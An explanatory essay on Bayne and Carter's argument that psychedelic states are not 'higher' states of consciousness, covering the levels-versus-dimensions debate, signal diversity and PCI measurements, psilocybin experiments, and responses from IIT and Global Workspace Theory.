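# Tim Bayne and Olivia Carter on the dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state

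## Levels and dimensions of consciousness up to 2016

In 2018 the philosopher Tim Bayne, of Monash University, and the neuroscientist Olivia Carter, of the University of Melbourne, published *Dimensions of Consciousness and the Psychedelic State*. They argued that LSD and psilocybin strengthen some aspects of consciousness and weaken others, so the drugs do not put people into a higher state of consciousness than ordinary wakefulness. They concluded that states of consciousness do not fall on a single scale from lower to higher. Bayne had already argued against such a scale for some years, mostly using cases from medicine and sleep.

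### Contents and global states

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature or, as Bayne (2007) also puts it in *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures*, if it has a perspective of its own. People have such a perspective when awake and when dreaming, and presumably lack one in a deep coma. Bayne compared being conscious to having a shape, because a conscious creature must have some particular experience, just as an object must be square, round or some other shape. People usually have many experiences at once. Bayne listed several of his own, including the noise of a neighbour's chainsaw, the words on the screen and a background feeling of fatigue.

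A conscious content is what a particular experience is of, whereas a global state of consciousness is a creature's overall conscious condition, such as alert wakefulness, dreaming or sedation. Bayne used to call these conditions "modes of consciousness". He and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy proposed distinguishing them from contents on the grounds that contents can occur together, while global states exclude one another. *How to study consciousness as a natural phenomenon* (Bayne, Bucci and Koroma, 2019), an interview with Bayne, uses the example of a trumpet and ice-cream. A person can hear a trumpet whether or not they are tasting ice-cream, but nobody is alertly awake and mildly sedated at the same time.

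Dolphins and some birds are an awkward case for the test because they sleep with part of the brain while another part stays awake. Bayne admitted in the interview that he was unsure what to say about them. If only whole animals have global states, we seem to ignore what we could learn from the sleeping half about the brain basis of sleep. If each hemisphere has its own, the notion of a global state is no longer connected to what the animal as a whole can do.

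A global state is something like a standing condition that determines what kinds of content a person can be conscious of and how far those contents can guide thought and action. It differs from the sum of everything the person is experiencing, which changes with every passing sound. Fortier-Davy and Millière (2020), in *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*, keep the two apart because the phrase "state of consciousness" makes them easy to confuse. Two people lying awake in the dark, one with a toothache and one with a tune in their head, have different experiences but, on this usage, are in the same global state.

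### The spread of "levels"

Doctors wanted a scale because patients who survive a coma may pass into one of several conditions, called disorders of consciousness. Patients in the vegetative state, now also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Patients in the minimally conscious state show inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes or obeying a simple command. They emerge from that state when they can communicate reliably or use everyday objects properly. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* describes the current classification as a single scale, with vegetative patients lowest and emerged patients highest. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, a 2025 review, research on such patients cast doubt on an older assumption that consciousness is either present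 or absent.

Bedside scoring encourages the same habit. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds separate scores for eye opening, speech and movement into a total between 3 and 15, so two patients with the same total may have quite different scores in the three categories.

Researchers then applied this vocabulary to other conditions. Anaesthesia researchers separate the level of consciousness from its content, and *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* explains how they test each. They assess level by whether the person opens their eyes, obeys a spoken command or reacts quickly, and content by which stimuli the person can report. A well-known chart by the neurologist Steven Laureys plots sleep, anaesthesia and coma by wakefulness and awareness. Most conditions fall near the diagonal. The exceptions are the vegetative state, in which the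 patient is awake but apparently unaware, and rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the phase of the most vivid dreams, in which the person is aware but not awake.

Epilepsy researchers adopted a similar pair of axes in the Ictal Consciousness Inventory, a questionnaire that scores what patients go through during seizures for level and content. Páleník (2024), in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, points out that the content score mixes hallucinations, déjà vu, the sense of another person in the room and the pleasantness of emotions. The answers correlate well enough to count statistically as one factor, but Páleník doubts that this makes them one thing.

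The notion of a level of consciousness passed from medicine into theory, mainly through Integrated Information Theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. Its proponents begin with five features that they take every experience to have: it exists for its own subject, has structure, is specific, is unified and has definite borders. They conclude that a physical system can support such an experience only if its parts act on one another so that the whole has causal powers the parts lack separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures roughly how much of this additional causal power would disappear if the system were divided at its weakest point. A camera sensor made of a million independent light detectors has no Φ as a whole, since dividing it changes nothing. According to IIT, consciousness is integrated information, and the amount of integrated information is the level of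 consciousness. Doctors use "level" in a somewhat different sense. As Páleník notes, Φ has no fixed link to any ability, and Tononi accepts that a plain grid of logic gates could have an arbitrarily large Φ while processing almost nothing.

Nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain. In 2013 Adenauer Casali and colleagues drew on integrated information theory to develop a practical index of the level of consciousness, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). The researcher sends a short magnetic pulse through the skull into the cortex and records the brain's electrical response from the scalp. A program turns the response into a table of ones and zeros showing which areas responded when, then measures how well the table compresses. The usual measure is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns needed to write out a sequence, so 01010101 scores low and an irregular string scores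 high. In dreamless sleep the pulse tends to produce either a brief local response or a uniform wave, and both compress well. In a waking brain, distant areas respond differently, so the table hardly compresses.

Researchers also apply compression to ordinary recordings, made without any pulse, to measure signal diversity, which is how varied and unpredictable the brain's activity is. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* (2017) describes the result as an operationally useful one-dimensional scale, with coma and propofol anaesthesia at the bottom and wakeful rest and REM sleep at the top. The scale places waking and dreaming side by side, although they differ in many other ways.

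Global Workspace Theory (GWT), the best-known rival to IIT, is primarily a theory of contents. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it, and Stanislas Dehaene and others later gave it a neural form. According to GWT, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel, mostly without awareness, and a content becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace from which many of them can use it. A driver sees a red light consciously because the information is available at the same time for braking, remembering and telling a passenger. Global states fit into the theory most naturally as differences in what can reach the workspace, or in how well other systems can draw on it.

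### A point of view without degrees

Bayne, Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued against the level view in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). On that view, global states of consciousness are degrees of one quantity, so one can rank them from least to most conscious. The more radical of their two objections was that the idea of such a quantity makes no sense.

They reasoned that being conscious means having a subjective point of view, which a creature either has or lacks. They compared this to membership of the United Nations, whose member states differ greatly in size and influence but are all equally members.

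Bayne, Hohwy and Owen granted that some creatures are conscious of more than others, but denied that this helps defenders of levels. A sighted person is conscious of colours and distant objects that a blind person does not experience, yet it would be wrong to call the sighted person more conscious. Hohwy explained the idea for a general audience in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness*, saying that a person is always either conscious or not, and that what varies is how much they are conscious of and what they do with it. This changes the questions for families and doctors to ask about a patient, such as whether she hears the voices at her bedside as voices or only as noise.

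The comparison with the United Nations illustrates this position more than it proves it, because not every yes-or-no property works like membership. A rod with any bend is bent, yet one rod can be more bent than another. *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* (2026) defends the view that "conscious" sometimes behaves like such a word. If so, there can be a sharp line between creatures with a point of view and creatures without one, and still be degrees of consciousness above the line. The example of the blind person is a better argument, since it rules out the most obvious candidate for what those degrees would measure, but a supporter of IIT could still propose Φ.

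### States without an order

The other complaint applies even if consciousness comes in degrees. In a ranking of global states, any two must be either equal or one higher than the other, and Bayne, Hohwy and Owen thought that for some pairs there is no fact about which is higher. They asked how dreaming compares with light sedation. Dreamers may have vivid and detailed experiences but have little control over them and hardly any contact with their surroundings. A lightly sedated patient is dull and slow but can still answer the anaesthetist. They likened this to comparing the economies of China and Brazil. Economies can be compared by size, growth rate, income per head and so on, and one country need not lead on all of them.

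Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose that there are only two dimensions, richness of content and control. Ordinary wakefulness scores 9 on both, dreaming scores 8 for richness and 3 for control, and light sedation scores 5 and 6. Wakefulness ranks above the other two because it scores higher on both dimensions. Dreaming scores higher than sedation for richness but lower for control, so to rank them one has to give richness a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and control the remaining 1 − *w*. Dreaming then totals 3 + 5*w* and sedation 6 − *w*, so dreaming ranks higher if *w* is more than one half and lower if it is less. Unless something about consciousness itself fixes the weight, the order depends on the weight one chooses.

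One pair of global states that cannot be ranked against each other is enough to refute the claim that all global states form a single ranking. Plenty of other pairs may still have a clear order, and it may still make sense for a doctor to say that a patient has improved on moving from the vegetative to the minimally conscious state. Páleník makes a related point about the word "healthy", which also depends on several measurements. Whether things with many dimensions can be ordered depends on how many reasonable ways there are of combining those dimensions.

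### Gating and functional capacities

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen proposed replacing levels with a multidimensional view, in which global states of consciousness are regions in a space with several dimensions. They sorted the likely dimensions into two families but did not give a complete list.

One family of dimensions concerns gating, the way a global state limits which kinds of content can become conscious. Bayne and Carter's clinical example is speech under sedation. At certain doses, a patient still hears speech but no longer understands it. The patient has lost one kind of content, rather than having less of every kind.

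The other family concerns functional capacities, which are a creature's abilities to report, reason about, attend to and remember the contents it has. The example is a brain-scanning test that Owen helped develop for patients who cannot speak or move on request. The examiner asks the patient to imagine playing tennis and, at another point, walking through the rooms of their house. The two tasks activate different parts of the brain, so a scanner can show whether the patient is complying. Some patients manage only the tennis task, and others only the house task. Counting successes would give both groups the same score and hide the difference between them.

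A scan that shows no response is weak evidence that a patient lacks a capacity, because patients drift in and out of alertness and may fail a task one day that they could do on another. Another worry is that a patient who imagines playing tennis and one who imagines walking through a house differ in their powers of imagination, not in their consciousness. Páleník thinks the main gap in the proposal is that nobody has a way to tell dimensions of consciousness from other mental differences. Bayne conceded in the 2019 interview that the 2016 paper gave no clear guidelines for this. He suggested starting from cases, for example by asking why we consider the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state distinct. Any plausible answer will mention the capacities that remain and the kinds of content the state allows.

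The paper's charts place several global states in a space whose axes are dimensions of consciousness. The positions are illustrative, since no one had measured them. Besides remarking briefly on infants and animals, Bayne and Carter used the picture to make two points. First, parts of the space may be empty because the brain cannot combine, for instance, a very narrow range of contents with full powers of reasoning. Second, the dimensions may interact. If a loss of attention also narrows the range of contents, and the narrower range leaves less to remember, scores will tend to fall together, and the states most familiar to doctors will lie close to a single line. A ranking of those states would then look right and be useful on the ward, even if it did not track any single quantity.

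That would explain why the level view seemed so natural for so long. It also makes the multidimensional view harder to test, since patients whose scores all fall together fit both accounts. Distinguishing the two requires states in which the dimensions vary independently.

### The exchange with Fazekas and Overgaard

The philosopher Peter Fazekas and the neuroscientist Morten Overgaard replied to the paper within months. They accepted that global states are multidimensional but objected that Bayne, Hohwy and Owen had overlooked variation in how conscious a person is of a particular content. Suppose a word flashes up on a screen so briefly that you catch only a smudge with perhaps a capital letter at the front. Fazekas and Overgaard would say that you are aware of the word, but to a lower degree than if it had stayed there. The degree depends on how far the experience falls short of normal,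 clear perception. In the version they worked out, an experience may be less intense, less specific or less stable over time, which they matched respectively to the strength, precision and duration of the brain's response. The blog Conscious Entities, in *Ways to be less conscious*, adds that on their account a person can be aware of the same scene to different degrees at different levels of visual processing, from light and dark through edges and shapes up to whole objects.

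In *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard*, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2016) did not accept the extra degrees that Fazekas and Overgaard had proposed. They agreed that perception can be faint or blurred, but attributed the blur to the content of the experience. On their view, you are as conscious of an indistinct smudge as you would be of a clear word, and seeing something less distinct does not give you less of a point of view. Fazekas and Overgaard restated their position in 2018, now allowing that high-level attention, and factors other than attention, might also affect the quality of an experience.

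It is hard to see what experiment would decide whether the vagueness of a glimpse lies in what the viewer is conscious of or in how conscious the viewer is of it. Both sides expect the viewer to report a vague glimpse, and both can accept the same brain recordings, so the answer will probably come from a theory of consciousness, if it comes at all. The answer makes little difference to the argument about global states. If awareness of a content does have degrees, and these depend on intensity, specificity and stability, then including them adds more dimensions.

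### The missing upper end

Nearly all the evidence up to this point concerned states that people think of as lower than wakefulness. In Carter and Preller (2020), *The Dimensions of Consciousness*, Carter recalls two drawbacks of relying on anaesthesia and brain injury. It is easy to imagine everything simply fading as a person slips towards unconsciousness, and people in these states usually cannot respond, so much of the writing had been hypothetical. Volunteers who have taken psilocybin can talk, rate their experiences and sit tests, but they had hardly figured in the debate. In 2014 *The effects of psilocybin and MDMA on between-network resting state functional connectivity* noted that nobody had considered where the psychedelic state belongs on the chart of wakefulness and awareness. It added that the state is an odd fit, since wakefulness is not reduced and awareness is altered without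 obviously being less. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen left open how a multidimensional account should describe the states that psychedelic drugs produce.

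## The 2017 claim of a higher state and the 2018 paper

In April 2017 the neuroscientist Michael Schartner and colleagues published *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, which reported higher signal diversity scores on LSD, psilocybin and ketamine than in ordinary wakefulness. Until then the scale had run from coma up to wakeful rest, and nobody had found a score above wakefulness with these measures.

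### Measuring signal diversity

The data came from three earlier experiments with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that active brain cells produce. Volunteers rested in the scanner with their eyes open, once after a placebo and once after a drug injected into a vein. Fifteen people received LSD (75 micrograms), 14 received psilocybin (2 milligrams), and 19 received ketamine, an anaesthetic, at a dose too low to make them unconscious. Ketamine acts on different receptors from the other two drugs, and Schartner and colleagues called it a psychedelic only for brevity.

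A program cut the recordings into two-second stretches and estimated the activity at 90 places in the brain. For each place, it wrote a 1 when the signal was above its average for that stretch and a 0 when it was below, producing a string of 1,200 digits. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads such a string from left to right and makes a cut as soon as the current piece differs from every earlier piece. The string 0100011011 splits into 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11, so it scores six. Ten zeros split into 0, 00, 000 and 0000, so they score four. The gap widens as strings get longer. A string of 1,200 zeros makes 48 complete pieces, while the most varied string of that length makes 205. The researchers divided each count by the count for the same digits in random order to get a score between 0 and 1, so pure noise scores highest.

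The result could have been misleading because all three drugs weaken alpha waves, a regular rhythm of about 8 to 15 cycles per second, and losing a strong rhythm is enough to make a signal less predictable. To allow for this, the team made artificial recordings in which each frequency was as strong as in the real ones but the timing of the waves was scrambled. They then divided the score for the real recordings by the score for the artificial ones.

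On this corrected score for single places in the brain, 12 of the 14 people on psilocybin, all 19 on ketamine and 14 of the 15 on LSD scored higher than on placebo. The group difference was statistically significant for ketamine and LSD. For psilocybin it was not significant on this or any other measure of diversity, although the abstract describes the increase as reliable for all three drugs. Before the correction, 93% of the LSD volunteers showed a large effect, meaning a difference of more than 0.7 standard deviations between their drug and placebo recordings. After it, no volunteer on any of the drugs did, so part of the original increase came from the weaker rhythms.

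Later the same day the volunteers rated 14 statements about the drug's peak, such as "My imagination was extremely vivid", and the researchers used the average as a measure of overall intensity. On psilocybin and ketamine, people whose corrected diversity rose more tended to report a more intense experience, with correlations above 0.5. The two people on psilocybin whose diversity did not rise also had the lowest intensity ratings. On LSD the only strong correlation was with a rating given inside the scanner, perhaps because the questionnaire was about a peak some two hours before the scan. But the ratings from inside the scanner did not correlate strongly with diversity for the other two drugs, and no single statement's ratings correlated consistently with diversity across all three. Schartner and colleagues called the correlations somewhat exploratory.

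The overall intensity score is also an odd measure of whether a state is higher, because two of its statements are "My thinking was muddled" and "I feared losing control of my mind". A person could score high partly because their thinking had got worse.

### The headline and the measure

Headlines announced a higher state of consciousness. Anil Seth, one of the paper's authors, said that the state was higher only on this one mathematical measure. The abstract includes the same restriction, and the discussion includes a warning that any talk of a "higher" state needs careful qualification. The following year, in Scientific American's *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness*, Seth and colleagues agreed with two critics that media reports can mislead by oversimplifying, sometimes with scientists' help, but complained that the critics had themselves oversimplified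 the diversity study.

Seth's restriction makes the claim much easier to defend, but the restricted claim no longer settles whether the psychedelic state is a higher state of consciousness. Researchers had come to treat signal diversity as a measure of the level of consciousness because it falls in anaesthesia and deep sleep, when people also stop responding, reasoning and forming memories. This does not imply that these abilities improve when signal diversity rises above its normal waking level. Schartner and colleagues took their result to mean that the one-dimensional scale extends upwards as well as downwards from wakefulness. They also cited the 2016 paper by Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, and suggested that its dimensions might help describe the drugs' effects.

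### What Bayne and Carter reviewed

In *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, Bayne and Carter (2018) asked what it would mean for a state of consciousness to be higher, and then whether the psychedelic state qualifies. They considered only peer-reviewed laboratory findings on psilocybin and LSD, and gave priority to common and reliable effects. Researchers had measured these effects with questionnaires or with psychophysics, which involves varying a stimulus precisely and recording what people can detect or tell apart. Bayne and Carter sorted the findings into sensory perception, cognitive function and experiences of unity.

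Carter had run psilocybin experiments in Zurich with the psychiatrist Franz Vollenweider, and these show in some detail what the drug improves and what it impairs.

### Sensory perception

In *Effects of psilocybin on time perception and temporal control of behaviour*, Wittmann, Carter and colleagues (2007) gave 12 volunteers a placebo, a medium dose of psilocybin (115 micrograms per kilogram of body weight) and a high dose (250 micrograms per kilogram) on different days. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was given on which day. According to the questionnaires, the medium dose mainly caused illusions and simple hallucinations such as flashes of light and geometric figures. The high dose also caused complex hallucinations and made it easier to remember and imagine things.

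Carter, Pettigrew and colleagues (2004) showed in *Psilocybin impairs high-level but not low-level motion perception* that richer visual experience does not bring sharper vision. Nine volunteers judged the direction of drifting stripes, and psilocybin did not change how much contrast they needed. They also viewed a field of dots, only some of which moved in a common direction, and psilocybin made them worse at identifying that direction. Judging the stripes requires only the detectors in the early visual system that respond to movement in a small patch of the image, whereas judging the dots requires the brain to combine movement across the whole field. So psilocybin impaired the combining of movement but not its early detection.

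The drug also makes still things seem to move. In a later experiment, *Cross-Species Evidence for Psilocin-Induced Visual Distortions*, people who had taken psilocin, the active substance the body makes from psilocybin, often classified static images as moving. The same experimenters tested six rats, whose accuracy at telling stimuli apart fell from 93% to 73%, and fell more when the task depended on motion than on brightness. The rat results make it unlikely that the illusion comes only from how people on psychedelics describe what they see.

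Carter also studied binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye receives a different picture. People usually see one picture for a few seconds, then the other, although nothing on the screen changes. The 12 volunteers in the timing study also took this test, and in 2005 Carter and her co-workers reported that they switched more slowly on psilocybin. Two years later the group reported the same slowing in ten people at 215 micrograms per kilogram, who also spent more of the time seeing a mixture of the two pictures. It is hard to say whether the slowing is a gain or a loss, because someone whose view alternates every four seconds does not seem more or less conscious than someone whose view alternates every two.

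### Attention, memory and time

Some people on psilocybin believe they can keep track of more things at once. This belief was part of the reason for an experiment that Carter, Burr and colleagues published in 2005 in *Using Psilocybin to Investigate the Relationship between Attention, Working Memory*. A computer showed eight volunteers 20 identical green dots and briefly marked between two and eight of them as targets. The dots then drifted about the screen for three seconds. When they stopped, four turned orange, and the volunteer had to pick the one that had been a target.

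To estimate how many dots the volunteers tracked, the researchers assumed that a person follows some targets perfectly and guesses about the rest. If there are *T* targets and the person can follow *k* of them, the chance of a right answer is *k*/*T* plus a quarter of (*T* − *k*)/*T*. The volunteers followed an average of 3.15 dots on placebo and 2.24 on 215 micrograms of psilocybin per kilogram. With five targets, these averages correspond to about 72% correct answers on placebo and 59% on psilocybin. Carter and colleagues suspected that the volunteers had become worse at ignoring distractions rather than lost attentional capacity itself.

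The same people did as well as before on a test of spatial working memory, in which they watched boxes light up and then touched them in the same order. Wittmann and colleagues used a similar test and found that people remembered shorter sequences at 250 micrograms per kilogram, but not at 115. The two results may differ because of the dose or because the groups were small.

On some days of the 2005 tracking experiment, the volunteers took ketanserin before psilocybin. Ketanserin blocks the serotonin 2A receptor, which researchers generally hold responsible for the psychedelic experience. It removed most of the unusual experiences, leaving mainly a drop in alertness, but people still tracked only 2.35 dots. Psilocybin also still slowed binocular rivalry after ketanserin. Poor tracking may therefore be an effect of the drug that accompanies the psychedelic state without being part of it, much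 as a painkiller might also cause drowsiness. This weakens the tracking result as evidence about the state itself, though people in the state do have the deficit.

Psilocybin changed time perception more selectively. Wittmann and colleagues played volunteers a tone lasting 1.5 to 5 seconds, then played it again and asked them to stop it after the same length of time. The drug had no effect on their timing of tones of up to 2.5 seconds. For tones of 4 seconds or longer, people on the high dose stopped the second tone too early. They also slowed down when tapping at a comfortable speed, from one tap every 692 milliseconds to one every 949. The drug made no clear difference when they tapped as fast as possible, so clumsiness alone does not explain the slower tapping. The researchers suggested that psilocybin impairs the timing of longer intervals because keeping track of them draws on attention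 and working memory.

Larger collections of studies show similar effects. *A Systematic Review of the Neurocognitive Effects of Psychedelics in Healthy Populations* covers oral doses of psilocybin from 115 to 428 micrograms per kilogram. At the peak of a dose of about 20 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person, working memory declined but memory for events did not. People also did worse on the Stroop test, which asks them to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Findings on spatial memory conflict, as they did in Zurich. *Acute effects of psilocybin on attention and executive functioning in healthy volunteers*, which pools results statistically, found slower responses in general as well as effects on accuracy. It suggests that changes in movement and vision may account for some of the slowing, and changes in attention for much of the loss of accuracy.

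### Experiences of unity

People who call the psychedelic state higher mean that the boundary between themselves and the world seemed to dissolve, or that everything seemed to be one. They are rarely thinking of dot-tracking. Barrett and Griffiths, in *Classic Hallucinogens and Mystical Experiences*, support these reports with controlled studies in which psilocybin brought about mystical-type experiences. The studies were double-blind, which limits how far people's expectations can account for the results.

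The Zurich experiments measured something similar with a scale called oceanic boundlessness. It covers pleasant changes in how the self and the world seem, an altered sense of time, and elation. Scores rose sharply in the eight volunteers in the tracking experiment, and rose with the dose in the 12 volunteers in the timing study. But on the high dose, the same 12 people also scored 45% of the maximum for disturbed thinking, compared with about 31% for the pleasant sense that the world had become unfamiliar.

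Wittmann and colleagues also found that people who reported stronger oceanic boundlessness, the experience people most often have in mind when they speak of a higher state, tended to have a larger drop in spatial memory, with a correlation of −0.73. They pooled the two doses to calculate this figure, which could exaggerate the link, but they had first checked that the link held at each dose separately. They found no such link for the other scales in the questionnaire, including the one for anxious loss of self. The group had only twelve people, too few to establish a general rule.

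A feeling of unity may not make consciousness itself more unified. A person who feels at one with the room has an experience with unusual content, but their sights, sounds and thoughts may be no more closely connected to each other than before.

### The argument against a higher state

Bayne and Carter's case against calling the state higher rests on the serious loss of functional capacities, and it has four steps.

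1. Patients with disorders of consciousness are in a lower state than healthy waking people in the sense that they have lost many capacities for using what they are conscious of.
2. If the psychedelic state were higher than wakefulness in that same sense, those capacities would generally improve.
3. They do not generally improve, and several get worse.
4. So the psychedelic state is not higher than wakefulness in that sense.

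The third step rests on experiments with 8 to 12 people each, but the later reviews support it. A possible objection to the second step is that healthy adults are already near their best and have little room to improve. That could explain why scores fail to rise, but not why people track fewer dots.

The words "in that sense" limit the claim. In his 2019 interview, Bayne allowed that the psychedelic state might be higher in some other sense. The argument does not apply to someone who means only that the brain's signals are more varied, as Seth did, or that the experience is more valuable. It rules out inferring from either of these that the LSD state is higher than ordinary waking in the same sense that ordinary waking is higher than the minimally conscious state. The popular use of "higher" tends to suggest this comparison.

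### The argument against levels

Bayne and Carter's wider conclusion, against the level view, does not follow from their narrower conclusion that the psychedelic state is not higher than wakefulness. If psilocybin made everything worse, so that people saw, felt and remembered less, the psychedelic state would not be higher than wakefulness, but that would be consistent with the level view, on which it would be a lower state.

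The wider conclusion therefore depends on both the gains and the losses. If the range of experience grows while attention and memory decline, neither wakefulness nor the psychedelic state is clearly higher than the other, as with dreaming and light sedation in the 2016 argument.

The evidence is firmer for the losses, which show up in tests with right and wrong answers, than for the gains. The gains in imagery and unity come almost entirely from questionnaires, and people may rate an experience as richer because it is strange. Signal diversity can be measured without relying on anyone's report, but its increase was not significant for psilocybin, the drug used in nearly all of Carter's tests. The timing study is perhaps the best evidence for a mixed pattern, since the same 12 people reported more vivid imagination and a greater sense of boundlessness while their memory and timing got worse.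 A supporter of levels who distrusts the questionnaires could accept all the test results and put the psychedelic state slightly below ordinary wakefulness.

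## Theories, objections and later measurements, 2018 to 2026

Bayne and Carter ended the 2018 paper by discussing the implications of their analysis for Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Integrated Information Theory (IIT). The mixed effects of psychedelics are harder to reconcile with IIT than with GWT, because IIT identifies the level of consciousness with a single quantity and GWT does not.

### Vivid contents in a poorly used workspace

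In the psychedelic state people seem to have more vivid contents but to make poorer use of them. A supporter of GWT can explain this by distinguishing what enters the workspace from how well other systems use it. Someone on psilocybin may have strong colours and drifting patterns in the workspace, while the systems for attention and memory receive this material but use it less well. The two can vary separately, and GWT does not require combining them into a single measure, so the theory fits the multidimensional view fairly easily.

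An experience that became more vivid as fewer systems could use it would be a bigger problem for this theory, on which availability alone makes a content conscious. The Zurich experiments do not provide a clear example. Volunteers could describe and rate their visions afterwards, so the visions were available to memory and speech. The volunteers tracked fewer moving dots, but the test did not measure how vivid the dots looked.

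### A richer state with less information

In the interview that Bayne and colleagues published in 2019, the interviewers Alessio Bucci and Matthieu Koroma took the 2018 argument as a challenge to IIT. They suggested that IIT's supporters might reply that "level" in the theory means the amount of Φ, not cognitive ability, so poor test scores do not show that the level has fallen. They added that the psychedelic state is not automatically a higher level under IIT either, and cited an analysis by the neuroscientist Andrew Gallimore that predated the dispute.

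Gallimore (2015), in *Restructuring consciousness*, started from brain scans of people on psilocybin. Normally, a network that is active during daydreaming and remembering becomes less active when the networks for demanding tasks become more active, and vice versa. Psilocybin weakens this opposition, and the brain passes through more patterns of activity in a less predictable order. Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues had based their entropic brain theory (2014) on the same findings. According to the theory, the ordinary waking brain is slightly on the orderly side of a midpoint between rigid order and disorder. Psychedelics increase its entropy, or unpredictability, and so move it towards disorder, which makes thought more fluid and less organised.

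Gallimore pointed out that, in IIT, more entropy does not necessarily mean more information or more consciousness. Information depends on how many past and future states of the brain its present state rules out. If neurons began firing at random, the brain would visit more states, but its present state would rule out fewer past and future ones.

Gallimore modelled the effect of the drug as a mixture of two probability distributions. One, *R*, gives the probability of each possible past state of the system, given the present state of some part of it. The other, *U*, is the distribution with the highest entropy, as if the present state ruled nothing out. The drug turns *R* into

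*R′* = (1 − *t*)*R* + *tU*,

where *t* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for a stronger effect. Suppose there are four possible past states, with probabilities of 50%, 50%, 0 and 0 in *R* and 25% each in *U*. If *t* is 0.2, the probabilities in *R′* are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, so two states that were impossible have become possible. The information is the distance from *U*, which in this simple case is the amount of probability one would have to move to make all four equal. That amount is 0.5 for *R* and only 0.4 for *R′*. Gallimore proved that, in general, the new distance is at most 1 − *t* times the old one. The same calculation works for future states.

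In IIT, an experience is richer when it is about more things at once, and its richness grows with the number of possible states in these distributions. Gallimore therefore concluded that the psychedelic state is richer than ordinary wakefulness, although each part of the brain specifies less information. These distributions also determine what each element of an experience is about, and broader distributions overlap more. The concepts of an apple and an orange already share some features. On the first deliberate LSD trip, the chemist Albert Hofmann saw the lady next door as a malevolent witch, and Gallimore suggested that two concepts people normally keep apart had merged. The same overlap might help people make unusual connections but also make it hard to keep their thoughts in order. If so, the gains and losses that Bayne and Carter listed would have a common cause.

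The effect on Φ is still uncertain, because Φ depends on integration as well as information. If integration did not change, the loss of information would put the psychedelic state somewhere between wakefulness and unconsciousness. But if areas of the brain influenced one another more strongly, Φ could rise even though each part specified less information. The recordings available in 2015 conflicted. MEG showed weaker synchrony on psilocybin in every frequency band, whereas functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, showed stronger links between networks.

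Neither kind of recording could have settled the matter, because two brain areas can be active together without influencing each other. Under the anaesthetic propofol, distant areas oscillate together very strongly but influence one another less. Gallimore tentatively predicted that classic psychedelics maintain Φ, and proposed testing this with magnetic pulses and the perturbational complexity index (PCI).

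### The test with magnetic pulses

Ort, Preller and colleagues combined transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) with electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) in people who had taken psilocybin, and described the work in *Characterization of Psilocybin-Induced Altered State Consciousness using TMS-EEG and Integrated Information Theory* (2018). The researchers included Tononi, who developed integrated information theory (IIT), and Vollenweider, who had run the Zurich experiments with Carter. In their full study, published in 2023, spontaneous signal diversity rose on psilocybin, but the perturbational complexity index (PCI) did not change.

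Spontaneous signal diversity and PCI both fall in deep sleep and anaesthesia, but in the psychedelic state diversity rises above its level in wakeful rest while PCI stays about the same. The likely reason is the one Gallimore gave for preferring pulses. A resting recording becomes more diverse if the brain's activity becomes more random, whatever the cause. Random activity should affect PCI much less, because PCI measures how a disturbance spreads from one area to others. The scale in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* therefore extends above wakeful rest only for spontaneous diversity.

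That is what Gallimore predicted, but the support is weaker than it may look. PCI is only a stand-in for Φ. It was designed to tell conscious people from unconscious ones, and it could miss a modest difference between two states in which people are wide awake.

The result also helps the level view. A ranking allows ties, so a supporter of IIT can put wakefulness and the psychedelic state at the same level and attribute all the differences between them to the structure of experience. Impaired memory and vivid imagery then don't count against the level view, because neither measures level.

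### What "level" already meant

Bayne replied in 2019 that supporters of IIT have to choose between two claims. They may be proposing a new use of the word "level" to mean the amount of integrated information. Bayne did not object to this, but could not see why anyone who didn't already accept IIT would adopt it. Or they may be claiming that this is what consciousness researchers have meant by "level" for a decade or more. Bayne thought this plainly wrong, because in current usage a person's level of consciousness cannot improve without a general improvement in cognitive and behavioural capacities.

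Current usage varies more than this suggests. Researchers who rely on signal diversity place REM sleep near the top of their scale, although a dreamer cannot follow an instruction or hold a conversation. In at least this one common state, they evidently separate level of consciousness from the dreamer's capacities.

A third possibility is that IIT might correct the clinical notion of level. Temperature has a similar history. People first judged it by touch, and physicists later found a quantity that explained most of those judgements and corrected the rest, such as the impression that a metal railing is colder than the wooden bench beside it. Bayne cannot easily rule this possibility out, since in the same interview he recommended starting the study of consciousness from claims that later findings can overturn, and the link between level and capacities could be one of them.

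But people came to trust thermometers because they worked for people with very different theories of heat. Φ has no comparable record, because nobody can calculate it for a brain, and researchers trust PCI mainly because it agrees with ordinary judgements about who is conscious. Those judgements rely heavily on what people can do or later report. For now, Bayne's challenge applies to anyone who uses Φ to overrule the older criteria, but not to the more modest claim that Φ is one useful quantity among several.

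### More than one psychedelic state

Fortier-Davy and Millière accepted the multidimensional view but criticised Bayne and Carter, doubting that there is a typical psychedelic state to compare with wakefulness. On a rough scale for LSD, 25 to 75 micrograms make the world seem strange without distorting it visually. Between 75 and 150 micrograms, real objects appear to change shape, and at higher doses people see things that are not there. One user who reported taking about 500 micrograms could barely see, as everything turned black and red. That is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a drug which enriches vision at one dose may impoverish it at another.

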